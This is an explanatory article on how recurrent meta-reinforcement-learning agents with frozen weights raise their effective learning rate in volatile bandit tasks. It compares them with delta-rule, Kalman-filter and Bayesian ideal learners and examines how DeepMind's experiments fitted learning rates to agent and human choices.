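# How Recurrent Meta-Reinforcement-Learning Agents Adapt Their Learning Rate Without Changing Their Weights

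## Learning rates, changing environments and networks that learn with fixed weights

A recurrent meta-reinforcement-learning agent is a neural network that researchers train by trial and error on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task of the same kind without further training. After training, they freeze its connection weights, the numbers in which a neural network ordinarily stores what it has learned, but the agent continues to learn. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind gave such an agent a gambling task in which the odds shifted slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The input did not indicate which kind of episode was under way, but the agent's choices still followed recent wins and losses more closely when the odds shifted quickly. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) later tested the agent on a task in which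 human volunteers had already shown the same adjustment, and found a similar pattern.

In most learning systems, a programmer chooses the learning rate, but nobody chose this one, and it doesn't appear in the agent's code.

### The two-armed bandit and the delta rule

The gambling task is a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. On each trial the player chooses the left or right arm, which pays either 1 or 0 with a probability that the player cannot see. In the simplest version the two probabilities stay fixed for the whole game, while in the versions that test for volatility they change during play. Designers often make the two probabilities sum to 1, so a loss on the right gives the same evidence as a win on the left, and the player needs only one estimate, v, of the probability that the left arm pays.

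The standard account of how v should move after an outcome r is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which psychologists proposed in 1972 to describe how animals come to expect food after a signal. It also goes by the name of delta rule:

v becomes v + α(r − v)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error that the rule adds to the estimate. If v is 0.5 and the arm gives a reward of 1, an α of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55 and an α of 0.3 moves it to 0.65. At α = 1, the estimate equals the last outcome.

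Rearranging the rule as (1 − α)v + αr shows that each update multiplies the old estimate by 1 − α. An outcome from k trials back (counting the latest as k = 0) therefore has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ. The estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes and the initial guess, whose weight also shrinks with each update. The learning rate α determines how quickly the weights shrink for older outcomes. With α = 0.1, the latest outcome has weight 0.1 and the one ten trials earlier has 0.035. With α = 0.3, the weights are 0.3 and 0.008.

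A running average fits the same formula if α shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of outcomes so far. By the 100th trial, the average moves by only one per cent of the error. This works well if the bandit never changes, but the average adjusts too slowly to be much use when the arms' payoffs have just swapped.

### What a fixed learning rate costs

Suppose the left arm has paid with probability 0.8 for a long time, so that v hovers around 0.8, and the probability then drops to 0.2 without any signal. After n trials at the new probability, v averages 0.2 + 0.6(1 − α)ⁿ. A player who always takes the arm with the better estimate should switch once v falls below 0.5, which happens when (1 − α)ⁿ falls below one half. This takes 7 trials with α = 0.1 and 2 trials with α = 0.3.

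The fast learner's estimate is noisier during long stable periods. An arm with a constant probability p produces outcomes with variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 0.8. Summing the squared weights that the delta rule gives to past outcomes shows that the estimate v has α/(2 − α) times that variance. It therefore fluctuates around p with a standard deviation of about 0.09 for α = 0.1 and about 0.17 for α = 0.3.

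This difference strongly affects how often each learner abandons a good arm. Starting from v = 0.8, two losses in a row lower the fast learner's estimate to 0.39, and it abandons an arm that still gives a reward on four trials out of five. Any given pair of trials has a 0.04 probability of being two losses, so this will happen regularly. The slow learner makes the same mistake only after five losses in a row, which have a probability of about 0.0003.

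| Learning rate α | Weight on the last five outcomes | Trials until the expected estimate falls below 0.5 | Standard deviation in a stable period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 14 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 7 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 2 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 99% | 1 | 0.26 |

No learning rate in the table both adapts quickly after a swap and stays steady between swaps, and which matters more depends on how often the arms swap. If they swap every 25 trials, the learner with α = 0.1 spends six or seven of every 25 on the wrong arm. That delay hardly matters when the arms swap every 500 trials, and the fast learner's jitter then does more harm. A player that meets both kinds of game would do best to change α as it plays, as an ideal learner does, but it would have to work out from the outcomes alone which kind of game it was in.

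Volatility is how often or how fast the hidden reward probabilities change. Outcome noise is the randomness that remains in the outcomes while those probabilities stay the same. Piray and Daw (2021) call it stochasticity in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*. Both make outcomes harder to predict, but volatility raises the best learning rate because it makes old outcomes less relevant, while noise lowers it because it makes each new outcome less informative.

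### A memory made of activity

A programmer could write an α that adjusts itself, and several models in psychology do just that. The agents at issue here have only a recurrent network, one whose units receive their own activity from the previous step along with the current input. The activity of all the units at one moment is the hidden state, h. In the simplest kind of recurrent network it changes from step to step as follows:

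hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here x is the input, f is a fixed squashing function, and W, U and b are the weights. Training changes the weights, and freezing them stops this permanently. But h still changes on every step, and because each h depends on the one before, it can carry traces of everything that has happened since the start of the game. h is also the only place the network can store these traces.

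A network with a single unit is enough to show that this can amount to learning. Drop the squashing function, put a weight of 0.9 on the unit's own previous activity and a weight of 0.1 on the latest reward from a single arm:

hₜ = 0.9 hₜ₋₁ + 0.1 rₜ

This is the delta rule with α = 0.1. The unit will track a drifting reward probability indefinitely without changing either of its two weights. But the example doesn't explain how a network could adapt its learning rate, because here the learning rate is itself one of the frozen weights. The trained agents, by contrast, have dozens of units, nonlinear responses and, in the DeepMind studies, gates, which are learned signals that multiply other activity and so control how much each unit keeps or overwrites.

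### Training on a family of tasks

Nobody sets the weights of these networks by hand, as in the one-unit example. They come out of a training recipe that Wang and colleagues set out in 2016. It starts from a distribution of tasks, such as all two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and goes like this:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a new task from the distribution and reset the hidden state.
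2. On every trial, feed the network its own last action and the reward that followed. The network outputs a probability for each action, from which the program samples the next choice, along with an estimate of the reward to come.
3. Use a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that total reward, over all steps of all episodes, goes up.
4. After training, stop adjusting the weights and test the agent on fresh tasks from the same distribution or a slightly altered one, with a reset before each episode as before.

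The network has to learn within each episode because every episode brings a new pair of reward probabilities. No fixed preference earns much reward across episodes, so training favors weights that make the network try both arms, track their rewards and settle on the better one. If the left arm were always better, training could simply build a preference for it into the weights. The reset between episodes prevents information about one bandit from carrying over to the next.

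The basic idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks on series of related problems, but in a supervised setting, where the network received the correct answer to the previous item as an extra input. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the last action and its reward. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) arrived at much the same design in *RL²* that same year. Their agent plays several episodes of each task and resets its hidden state only when the task changes.

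In the simplest of the 2016 experiments, the reward probabilities of the two arms were independent of each other and constant within an episode. The network had 48 recurrent units and trained for 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each. Wang and colleagues then set the training algorithm's learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes. The agent lost less reward to inferior choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for bandit problems, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal solution for this case. The published curves average the best five of 100 randomly drawn training settings (chosen on one half of the test episodes and scored on the other), so they show the performance of good agents rather than typical ones. When the experimenters removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance, which rules out most other explanations. Information about which arm is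 better has to enter through the reward input, and with the weights frozen it has to stay in the hidden state.

The procedure an agent learns also fits the family of tasks it trained on. Agents trained on bandits whose arm probabilities summed to 1 did better on such bandits than agents trained on independent arms, but worse on bandits with independent arms.

Several researchers have looked at what the hidden state holds. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) again trained a bandit agent of this type, averaged its hidden state over 100 episodes for each of several reward probabilities, and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The averages traced paths that began at the same point and drifted apart over the episode, ending in different regions for different probabilities. The activity therefore reflects the reward probabilities, but this kind of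 plot cannot show that the agent's choices depend on the pattern.

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) describes a more telling comparison of RL² agents. The experimenters trained a version whose hidden state they reset after every episode, and from the second episode on they gave it the identity of the current task as an input instead. Once trained, this version, like the ordinary agent, picked a random arm in the first episode and the best arm from then on. The paper concludes that the ordinary agent carries a belief state between episodes, which is a probability distribution over the hidden facts of the task given everything observed so far. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that knowing the task is enough to produce the behaviour. A network could carry that knowledge in some other form, or carry other information too.

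### Two loops and two learning rates

This recipe involves two learning processes, usually called the outer loop and the inner loop. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), the outer loop is the training of the weights, which shapes the network into an inner-loop learning algorithm that runs in the network's activity and can continue after the weights are frozen. In gradient-based meta-learning, by contrast, the system is trained to find good starting weights, which it then adjusts separately for each new task. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, classify recurrent agents as memory-based learners, in which the division into two stages is only implicit.

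Each loop has its own learning rate, and confusing the two makes the main finding sound either trivial or impossible. The outer loop's learning rate scales each change to the weights. The experimenter sets it before training, and in the 2018 volatility experiment it was 0.00005.

The inner loop's effective learning rate is a property of behaviour, so the experimenter has to estimate it from the agent's choices. The usual method is to treat the choices as if they came from a delta-rule learner that tends to pick the arm with the higher estimated value, and find the α that makes those choices most probable. The fitted α describes how far choices move after an outcome, and how well it does so depends on how closely the system resembles a delta-rule learner. Because the method works on any record of choices and outcomes, whether from a network, a student or a monkey, a fitted α of 0.3 is no evidence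 that the number 0.3 exists anywhere inside the system.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues pointed out that the learning rates they fitted to the agent's behaviour were orders of magnitude larger than the training rate. The comparison is loose because the two rates have different units. The training rate scales a step in weight space, while the fitted rate is a fraction of a prediction error. A stronger argument is that the outer loop is off during testing, so its learning rate is effectively zero in every episode, calm or volatile. Any difference in how strongly the agent responds to a loss must therefore come from the hidden state.

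## How an ideal learner sets its learning rate

In a few simple cases, the best learning rate can be calculated exactly and used as a standard for judging a trained agent. A bandit's all-or-nothing rewards complicate the algebra, so it is easier to start with rewards that can take any value.

### A quantity that drifts

Suppose a machine's payouts vary around a hidden average. On each trial the average takes a random step with variance q, and the payout is the new average plus independent noise with variance s. Here q measures volatility and s measures outcome noise. If the learner knows both, and the steps and the noise follow normal distributions, the best possible estimate comes from the Kalman filter, a method dating from 1960. The filter stores an estimate m and its variance w, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. On each trial it does the following:

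1. Add the drift variance, giving P = w + q, because the average has moved since the last outcome.
2. Compute the gain, K = P/(P + s).
3. After outcome o, change m to m + K(o − m).
4. Reduce the variance w to (1 − K)P, because the outcome has added information.

Step 3 is the delta rule with K as its learning rate. P + s is the expected squared prediction error, so K is the share of that error that comes from not knowing the average. When that share is large, the estimate should move a long way toward the new observation.

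After enough trials, the variance removed in step 4 equals the variance added in step 1. Then KP = q, and substituting for K gives a quadratic equation whose positive solution is P = (q + √(q² + 4qs))/2.

| Drift variance q | Noise variance s | Steady P | Steady gain K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.13 | 0.22 |

The learning rate rises with volatility and falls with noise. The steady gain K depends only on q/s, the ratio of drift variance to noise variance, which is why *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* fixes the noise variance at 1 when fitting a Kalman filter to people's choices. When this ratio is small, K is close to the square root of q/s, so doubling the learning rate requires about four times the drift variance at the same noise variance.

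The gain also changes at the start of a game. With q = 0.01, s = 1 and an initial variance of 1, it is 0.50 for the first outcome, 0.34 for the second and 0.12 for the tenth, and it eventually settles near 0.10. An agent's learning rate may therefore fall early in an episode just because its estimate has improved, not because it has learned anything about volatility.

As Piray and Daw point out, a Kalman filter's learning rate depends on how many outcomes have come in, not on what they were. A filter set up for q = 0.01 will settle at a learning rate of 0.10 and stay there even if the average becomes more volatile. A learner that doesn't know the volatility has to estimate it along with the average.

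### Estimating volatility as well as reward

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, built a learner of this kind for a task in which either blue or green paid on each trial. (Human volunteers played the same task, with results that belong to a later section.) The model has three levels:

- **Reward probability, r.** Blue pays with probability r and green with probability 1 − r.
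- **Volatility, v.** The next trial's r comes from a beta distribution, a curve confined to values between 0 and 1. It is centred on the current r, and its width is exp(v). A large v allows large moves.
- **Rate of change of volatility, k.** From trial to trial, v itself takes a normally distributed step whose size depends on exp(k). A large k describes a world that passes quickly between calm and volatile periods.

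Without the third level, the learner would treat the environment as equally changeable at all times and could not use stable periods to make its estimate more precise.

The learner stores a probability for every combination of r, v and k on a grid, and all combinations start out equally probable. On each trial it first spreads the probabilities out to allow for possible changes in v and r. It then multiplies each one by the probability of the observed outcome under that combination and rescales them to sum to 1. Its prediction is the mean of r. A run of surprising outcomes raises the estimated volatility because such a run is improbable when v is low and r therefore stays close to its old value.

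No learning rate appears in these equations, but a short calculation gives the effective one. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the learner's distribution over r just before an outcome. After a win, Bayes' rule moves the mean to μ + σ²/μ. Dividing that shift by the prediction error, 1 − μ, gives

effective learning rate = σ²/(μ(1 − μ))

and a loss gives the same result. The denominator is the variance of the next outcome, so this is the Kalman gain again: the variance of the estimate divided by the variance of the outcome. With μ = 0.75, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a learning rate of 0.013, and one of 0.2 gives 0.21.

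Under the principle of precision-weighting, the next outcome should count for more, for a given prediction, when precision is low. Precision is how certain an estimate is. Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction in stochastic, changing, and structured environments*, define it as the negative logarithm of σ and looked for it inside trained networks. In the Behrens model, volatility affects the learning rate only through precision, because a higher v widens the distribution over r.

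Behrens and colleagues stress that their learner keeps no record of past outcomes, because the current probabilities summarise them all. Everything it has inferred, including how volatile the world is, is held in a stored state that a fixed rule revises on each trial. A recurrent network with frozen weights could in principle adapt the same way, using its hidden state as the stored state. However, each of the learner's updates involved numerical integration over a five-dimensional grid, so a network with a few dozen units would need an approximation that takes less computation.

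### When the hidden probability jumps

In the blue-and-green task, r stayed constant for a while and then jumped. A change-point model assumes that on each trial r has a small probability h, the hazard rate, of jumping to a new value anywhere between 0 and 1, and otherwise stays the same. Behrens and colleagues also built a version of their learner on this assumption, with the jump probability as its volatility. The two versions predicted different choices on only 9 of 580 trials, so choices in that task are weak evidence of which assumption a player makes.

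A worked case shows how a change-point learner adjusts. Suppose it is certain that an arm has been paying with probability 0.8, it knows that h is 0.02 (one jump every 50 trials on average), and the arm then loses six times in a row. Applying Bayes' rule after each loss gives these values:

| Losses in a row | Probability that the arm has changed | Estimated reward probability | Standard deviation of the estimate | Learning rate for the next outcome |
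|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

(The estimate starts slightly below 0.8, and the standard deviation slightly above zero, because the arm might jump before the next trial.)

The first loss has little effect. By the fourth, the learning rate is 20 times higher, because two explanations are about equally probable: the arm's reward probability is still 0.8 and the losses were bad luck, or it has jumped to a lower value. These explanations imply very different values of r, so precision is at its lowest. As further losses rule out the first explanation, precision recovers and the learning rate falls again. This learner's estimate drops from 0.8 to below 0.5 after four losses in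 a row, whereas a delta rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.02 would need 24.

The shape of the burst in learning rate after a change depends on whether outcomes are magnitudes or wins and losses. With magnitudes, one value far from the current estimate can reveal a change, and the best response is to discard the old estimate at once. Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, found that people do this. With wins and losses, no single outcome is that informative, and they found that people's learning rates stayed raised for longer. A bandit agent that learns from wins and losses should therefore also keep its learning rate raised for longer.

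The size of an error also affects the learning rate less when the learner assumes gradual drift. *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* (Foucault, Weber and Hunt, 2025) compared ideal learners for environments with abrupt change points and environments with gradual drift, in a task with continuous outcomes. The change-point learner's rate rose steeply with the size of the error and approached 1 for the largest errors, while the drift learner's rate stayed fairly flat. Two groups of 30 people were told how their environment worked, and each group behaved more like the ideal learner for its own environment.

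### Slow and fast adjustment

"Adapting the learning rate to volatility" can refer to a fast or a slow adjustment, and the literature often conflates the two. The fast adjustment occurs after each suspected change and fades within several trials, as in the table above. The slow adjustment depends on an estimate of volatility and can last for a whole block of trials.

The learner in the table makes only the fast adjustment, because its hazard rate is fixed at 0.02. Its average learning rate would still be higher in a block where the arms swap every 25 trials than in one where they swap every 500, because it would have more bursts of fast learning. A higher fitted learning rate in volatile blocks is therefore weak evidence that a learner, human or artificial, estimates volatility.

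The learner that Behrens and colleagues built also adjusts slowly. In their simulation, r stayed at 0.75 for 120 trials, and by then the learner assigned high probability to the world being stable and staying that way. Then r dropped to 0.2. After 15 trials, the learner's probability distribution had two peaks, one for an unchanged world and one for a changing world with a low r. After another 25 trials, it assigned high probability to the new r, but it still gave more weight to further change than it had before the drop, so it would react faster the next time.

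The slow estimate of the hazard rate also determines how easily a burst of fast learning starts. In the six-loss example, a learner that estimates the hazard rate at 1 in 500 needs five losses before a change becomes more likely than not. With an estimate of 1 in 50 it needs four, and with 1 in 10 it needs two.

An experimenter can isolate the slow adjustment by measuring the learning rate when no recent surprise could have caused a burst. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues had volunteers estimate where crabs would appear on islands that differed in how noisy the outcomes were. People's learning rates dropped quickly within each visit. Over the experiment, they also came to differ between islands on the first trial of a return visit, before any new error could affect them. This adjustment is slower than tracking volatility over one block,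 since people had to remember a setting for each island, but the same first-trial measurement would work for a block-long estimate.

### Why volatility and noise are hard to tell apart

So far, the learner has either known the noise level or, with wins and losses, the reward probability has determined it. When both noise and volatility are unknown, they are easy to confuse because an increase in either makes payouts change more from one to the next. In the drifting-payout example, the difference between consecutive payouts has variance q + 2s, where q is the volatility and s is the noise. This variance is 2.25 both when q = 2.05 and s = 0.1 and when q = 0.01 and s = 1.12, but the ideal learning rate is 0.96 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

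A learner can distinguish noise from drift by the order of the outcomes. Noise shifts one payout and the next tends to come back, whereas drift shifts all the later payouts too. Piray and Daw describe this difference using autocorrelation, the correlation between successive outcomes, which increases with volatility (faster drift) and decreases with noise.

The same clue is available in a bandit task. Suppose one arm always pays with probability 0.5, while the other arm's probability of paying switches between 0.9 and 0.1, with a 10% chance of switching on each trial. In the long run, both arms pay half the time and their outcomes have the same variance, 0.25. But an outcome matches the previous one 76% of the time on the switching arm, compared with 50% on the constant arm. A learner can therefore tell only from the streaks that the switching arm is worth tracking closely.

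Piray and Daw built a learner that uses this information. It keeps about 100 guesses, each pairing a possible volatility with a possible noise level. It runs a Kalman filter for each guess and gives more weight to guesses whose filters predicted the latest outcome well. The more it attributes a surprise to volatility, the less it attributes that surprise to noise. In simulations that crossed two levels of volatility with two of noise, the learner estimated both correctly, and its learning rate rose with volatility and fell with noise.

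Then they disabled one half of the model at a time, and each time the learner adjusted its learning rate in the wrong direction. A learner that couldn't revise its noise estimate attributed all extra variability to volatility, so it sped up when noise increased instead of slowing down. One that couldn't revise its volatility estimate attributed the extra variability to noise, so it slowed down when the world became more volatile.

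Two classic findings from animal learning fit the intact model. Rats that had learned to associate a tone with a moderate shock learned faster about a stronger shock if a few unexpected trials without any shock came just before the switch. Yet animals rewarded on only half the trials take longer to stop responding when rewards cease than animals rewarded every time. Both groups experienced extra unpredictability, but the rats saw an abrupt break after a stable period, which suggests volatility, while the half-rewarded animals saw uniform randomness, which suggests noise. A model that learns only about volatility wrongly predicts that the half-rewarded animals will stop responding sooner. Piray and Daw acknowledge that each experiment has other possible explanations.

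The evidence on whether people can separate noise from volatility is mixed. In *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, Piray and Daw (2024) asked 223 people to catch bags that an unseen moving bird dropped and wind blew off course. In the two blocks where the bird moved little, the variances imply ideal learning rates of 0.39 and 0.22, as in the second and third Kalman examples. On average, people's learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise, though they were generally above the ideal. But about 30% of participants adjusted the wrong way for noise, and 35% for volatility.

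*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) found that its 70 participants, on average, raised their learning rates with volatility but showed no consistent response to noise. Removing an ideal learner's ability to track either volatility or noise did not reproduce this pattern, but making it track both too coarsely did. This suggests that people estimate noise but often mistake it for volatility.

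Foucault and colleagues offer another explanation for the disagreement. Piray and Daw told participants that the bird moved a little on every trial, while Pulcu and Browning did not explain how their task changed. Without that information, people may have expected sudden jumps. A change-point learner briefly raises its learning rate after large errors, and noise makes large errors more frequent. Its average learning rate can therefore rise with noise, even though noise lowers the rate for any error of a given size. Noise should reliably lower the learning rate of a learner that assumes gradual drift, but for a learner that expects jumps, this prediction holds only when comparing errors of equal size.

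The reversed adjustments also appeared in a much larger sample. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, gave the bird task to 2,532 people and classed those with clear patterns into three groups: 526 who adjusted correctly to both noise and volatility, 349 who learned faster as noise increased, and 315 who learned more slowly as volatility increased. More than half the sample fell into none of these groups, so the three types are better read as extremes than as a division of the population.

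Testing an artificial agent by varying only volatility is therefore incomplete, because a learner that raises its learning rate whenever outcomes become less predictable, whatever the cause, would also pass. To detect such a learner, an experimenter has to increase the noise while holding volatility constant and check whether the learning rate rises or falls.

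## Meta-reinforcement-learning agents on bandits of varying volatility

Two DeepMind experiments, published in 2016 and 2018, are the main evidence that recurrent agents with frozen weights learn faster when their environment is volatile. In the first, each episode was either calm or volatile throughout, while in the second the volatility changed halfway through. In both, the learning rate that the researchers fitted to the agent's choices rose with volatility. But the agents may not have been adjusting anything like a learning rate, because several other kinds of behaviour also raise the fitted rate.

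### Calm and volatile episodes without a cue

For the 2016 experiment, Wang and colleagues used a two-armed bandit with mirrored reward probabilities, p and 1 − p, that jumped at random times. The jumps came often in volatile episodes and rarely in calm ones. Every reward was 1 or 0, and the agent could tell the two kinds of episode apart only from its own run of wins and losses. (The paper's text gives 100 steps per episode and its list of settings gives 150.)

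The agent was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network with 48 units. Each unit in this kind of recurrent network keeps its contents from one step to the next by default, and gates control what it erases, takes in and outputs. The network received its last action, its last reward and the number of the current step.

Wang and colleagues trained the network with advantage actor-critic, in which the network's action probabilities are the actor and its reward prediction is the critic. The algorithm changes the weights to make an action more probable when it brings more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable when it brings less. Early in training, an extra term in the objective favoured random choices so that the agent would keep trying both arms. They reduced this term to zero by the end of training.

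Performance was measured by regret, the expected reward that an agent gives up by not choosing the better arm. If the arms pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.6 to the regret. The trained agent had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a delta-rule learner with a fixed α of 0.5, the value that did best on average over this mix of episodes. An α of 0.5 puts 97% of the weight on the last five outcomes, so for it to do best, either the payoff probabilities must have jumped often or the outcomes must have contained little noise.

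The two standard algorithms were poorly suited to this task. UCB chooses the arm with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for rarely tried arms, and its usual form is designed for arms that never change. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each arm from a current probability distribution over that arm's value, then chooses the arm with the higher draw. The version in this experiment modeled change as gradual drift at one fixed volatility, but the actual arms jumped at two different rates. Neither algorithm is designed to exploit mirrored arms. Beating them is therefore only weak evidence of a flexible learning rate, as are later results of this type. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports higher returns than Thompson sampling on three-armed bandits for a transformer, a network that processes a long window of past inputs directly instead of compressing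 them into a hidden state.

The win over the fixed-rate learner is more relevant, but an agent with a constant learning rate could also beat that learner by choosing less randomly once the better arm was clear. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the learning rate itself.

### How to fit a learning rate to choices

Finding the α that makes a record of choices most probable is an example of maximum likelihood. The method needs a rule that turns estimates into choices as well as one that updates the estimates. The most common choice rule is the softmax. For two mirrored arms, with v as the estimated probability that the left arm pays, it is

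probability of choosing left = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2v − 1)))

The inverse temperature β sets how consistently the learner follows its estimate. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and at very high values the learner almost always takes the arm that looks better. The fit then goes as follows:

1. Pick trial values for α and β.
2. Run the delta rule through the outcomes that the player actually received.
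3. Before each outcome, use the softmax to calculate the probability of the choice that the player actually made.
4. Multiply these probabilities together to get the likelihood, and repeat with other values of α and β until it stops rising.

Suppose a player chooses left three times, winning twice and then losing, and switches to right on the fourth trial. With β = 5 and a starting estimate of 0.5, two candidate learning rates give these probabilities:

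| Trial | Choice | Outcome | Probability of the choice, α = 0.1 | Probability of the choice, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | win | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | left | win | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 3 | left | loss | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 4 | right | – | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The likelihoods are 0.09 and 0.29, so these four choices favour the higher rate by about three to one. Real fits need far more data. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025), for instance, demonstrates its fitting software on 64 sessions from nine mice that had to track which of two spouts was giving water.

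In 2016, Wang and colleagues joined test episodes of the same kind into blocks of ten and fitted each block separately. They compared four models:

| Model | Free in each block | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| b | β | α = 0.5, no lapses |
| ab | α and β | no lapses |
| be | β and lapse rate ε | α = 0.5 |
| abe | α, β and ε | nothing |

A lapse is a choice that doesn't depend on the estimated values. Extra parameters always improve a fit, so Wang and colleagues scored the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each parameter. In a block of 1,000 choices, an added parameter has to multiply the likelihood by about 32 to improve the model's score. With 150 steps per episode the factor would be 39, so the discrepancy over episode length hardly matters here.

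Models with a free α scored better on the agent's choices than those without. As a control, Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on the fixed-rate learner's choices, where a free α brought no benefit. The agent's fitted α was higher in volatile episodes than in calm ones, while the control's stayed at its true value in both.

The plot is better evidence than the model comparison, because only the plot connects the fitted learning rate to volatility. The model comparison tested a separate α for every block against a fixed α of 0.5, not against a single value fitted to all the blocks together. It would therefore also have favoured the models with a free α for an agent with a constant learning rate of 0.3. It could hardly have favoured them for the control, whose true learning rate was the same 0.5 that the simpler models assumed.

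Adding a lapse rate further improved the fit to the agent's choices, and Wang and colleagues concluded from this that the agent's algorithm is not exactly the delta rule. A lapse rate helps when a few choices are nearly impossible under the model. With v = 0.9 and β = 10, for example, the softmax gives a choice of the right arm a probability of about 0.0003, and one such choice would greatly lower the likelihood of an otherwise good fit. A lapse rate of 5% raises that probability to 0.025. But those choices may have a cause that the delta rule cannot express, which a lapse rate would leave unexplained.

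### Volatility that changes within an episode

In 2018, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick trained another 48-unit LSTM on the task that Behrens and colleagues had given to human volunteers. The arms were again mirrored, but the points for a win now varied from trial to trial, averaging 50, and the agent saw both arms' amounts before it chose. If left offers 40 points and right offers 60, left is the better choice only if its probability of winning is above 0.6. Because this break-even point changes from trial to trial, the choices give more information about the agent's estimate than a plain preference for left or right would, which helps with the fitting.

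The test consisted of 400 episodes of 200 trials each, with the weights frozen. In some episodes, the left arm's reward probability stayed at 0.25 or 0.75 for 100 trials, then alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 trials. In the others, the volatile half came first. Using both orders matters because, if the calm half had always come second, the usual early decline in learning rate could have been mistaken for a response to calm conditions.

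Wang and colleagues tracked the learning rate over time by fitting the delta rule to a window of ten consecutive trials, which they moved forward one trial after each fit. Ten choices from one episode would provide very little information, so they pooled the same ten trials from all episodes with the same order of blocks. Only choices inside the window counted directly towards the likelihood, but earlier outcomes still affected the fit through the value estimate at the start of the window.

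The training process was repeated eight times with different random seeds. The fitted learning rates were higher in volatile blocks than in calm ones, similar to the pattern in people. The lowest mark on the learning-rate axis of the published plots is about 0.05, or 1,000 times the outer loop's learning rate.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated delta-rule learner with a fixed learning rate, and recovered the true rate without bias. The sliding window therefore doesn't create false differences in learning rate, at least for a learner that follows the delta rule.

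The block averages also mix any slow adjustment to volatility with the fast bursts after each reversal. The test reversals came 25 trials apart, so a learning rate could be fitted to a ten-trial window late in each stretch, when the burst should have faded. If that rate were still higher than in calm blocks, it would point to the slow adjustment.

### The training blocks were not like the test blocks

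The agent had spent 40,000 episodes in environments whose volatility changed. Wang and colleagues meant this training to stand in for the experience of calm and changeable situations that people bring to the laboratory. It used a simplified version of the model that Behrens and colleagues had built, with only two levels of volatility:

- In the calm state, the better arm paid with probability 0.75 and the arms never swapped.
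- In the volatile state, the better arm always paid, the other never did, and the arms had a 20% chance of swapping after each trial.
- After each trial, the environment had a small chance k of passing from one state to the other. The logarithm of k varied between −4.5 and −3.5 from episode to episode, which (for natural logarithms) means one change of state every 33 to 90 trials on average.

The outer loop used a discount factor of 0.1 per step, so reward beyond the current trial had almost no weight. This would discourage useful exploration in many bandits, but it does little harm here because the arms are mirrored. An outcome on one arm is equally informative about the other, so the agent never has to give up reward to gain information.

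The volatile training state was quite different from the volatile blocks of the test:

| | Calm training | Volatile training | Calm test | Volatile test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better arm pays | 75% | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| Average gap between reversals | none | 5 trials | none | 25 trials |
| Outcome variance from noise | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Left arm's result matches its previous one | 63% | 80% | 63% | 67% |

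In three of the four rows, the volatile test blocks are closer to calm training than to volatile training. They differ from calm training in that they contain reversals. No calm period in training had one, so a string of losses on a previously good arm was strong evidence that the environment had left the calm state.

The difference also affects how fast the agent should learn. In the volatile training state, a single outcome reveals which arm is currently better, so the ideal learner's formula gives a learning rate of 1. Leaving aside the points on offer, the best policy there is to follow the last outcome. In the volatile test blocks, that policy would pick the better arm only about 78% of the time, because the better arm loses one time in five by chance. An agent that kept its training policy would therefore learn too fast in the test, so a high fitted rate doesn't mean that the agent's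 rate was close to ideal.

Volatility and noise changed together in training, which is a bigger problem for the interpretation. The volatile state had no outcome noise, and low noise alone is a reason to learn faster. The agent could therefore have learned to respond to noise rather than volatility, giving the latest outcome more weight whenever outcomes seemed less noisy. The test blocks differ much less in noise, with variances of 0.19 and 0.16, so this rule alone would probably not produce a large effect there. But the small difference still shifts the ideal learning rate in the same direction as volatility does.

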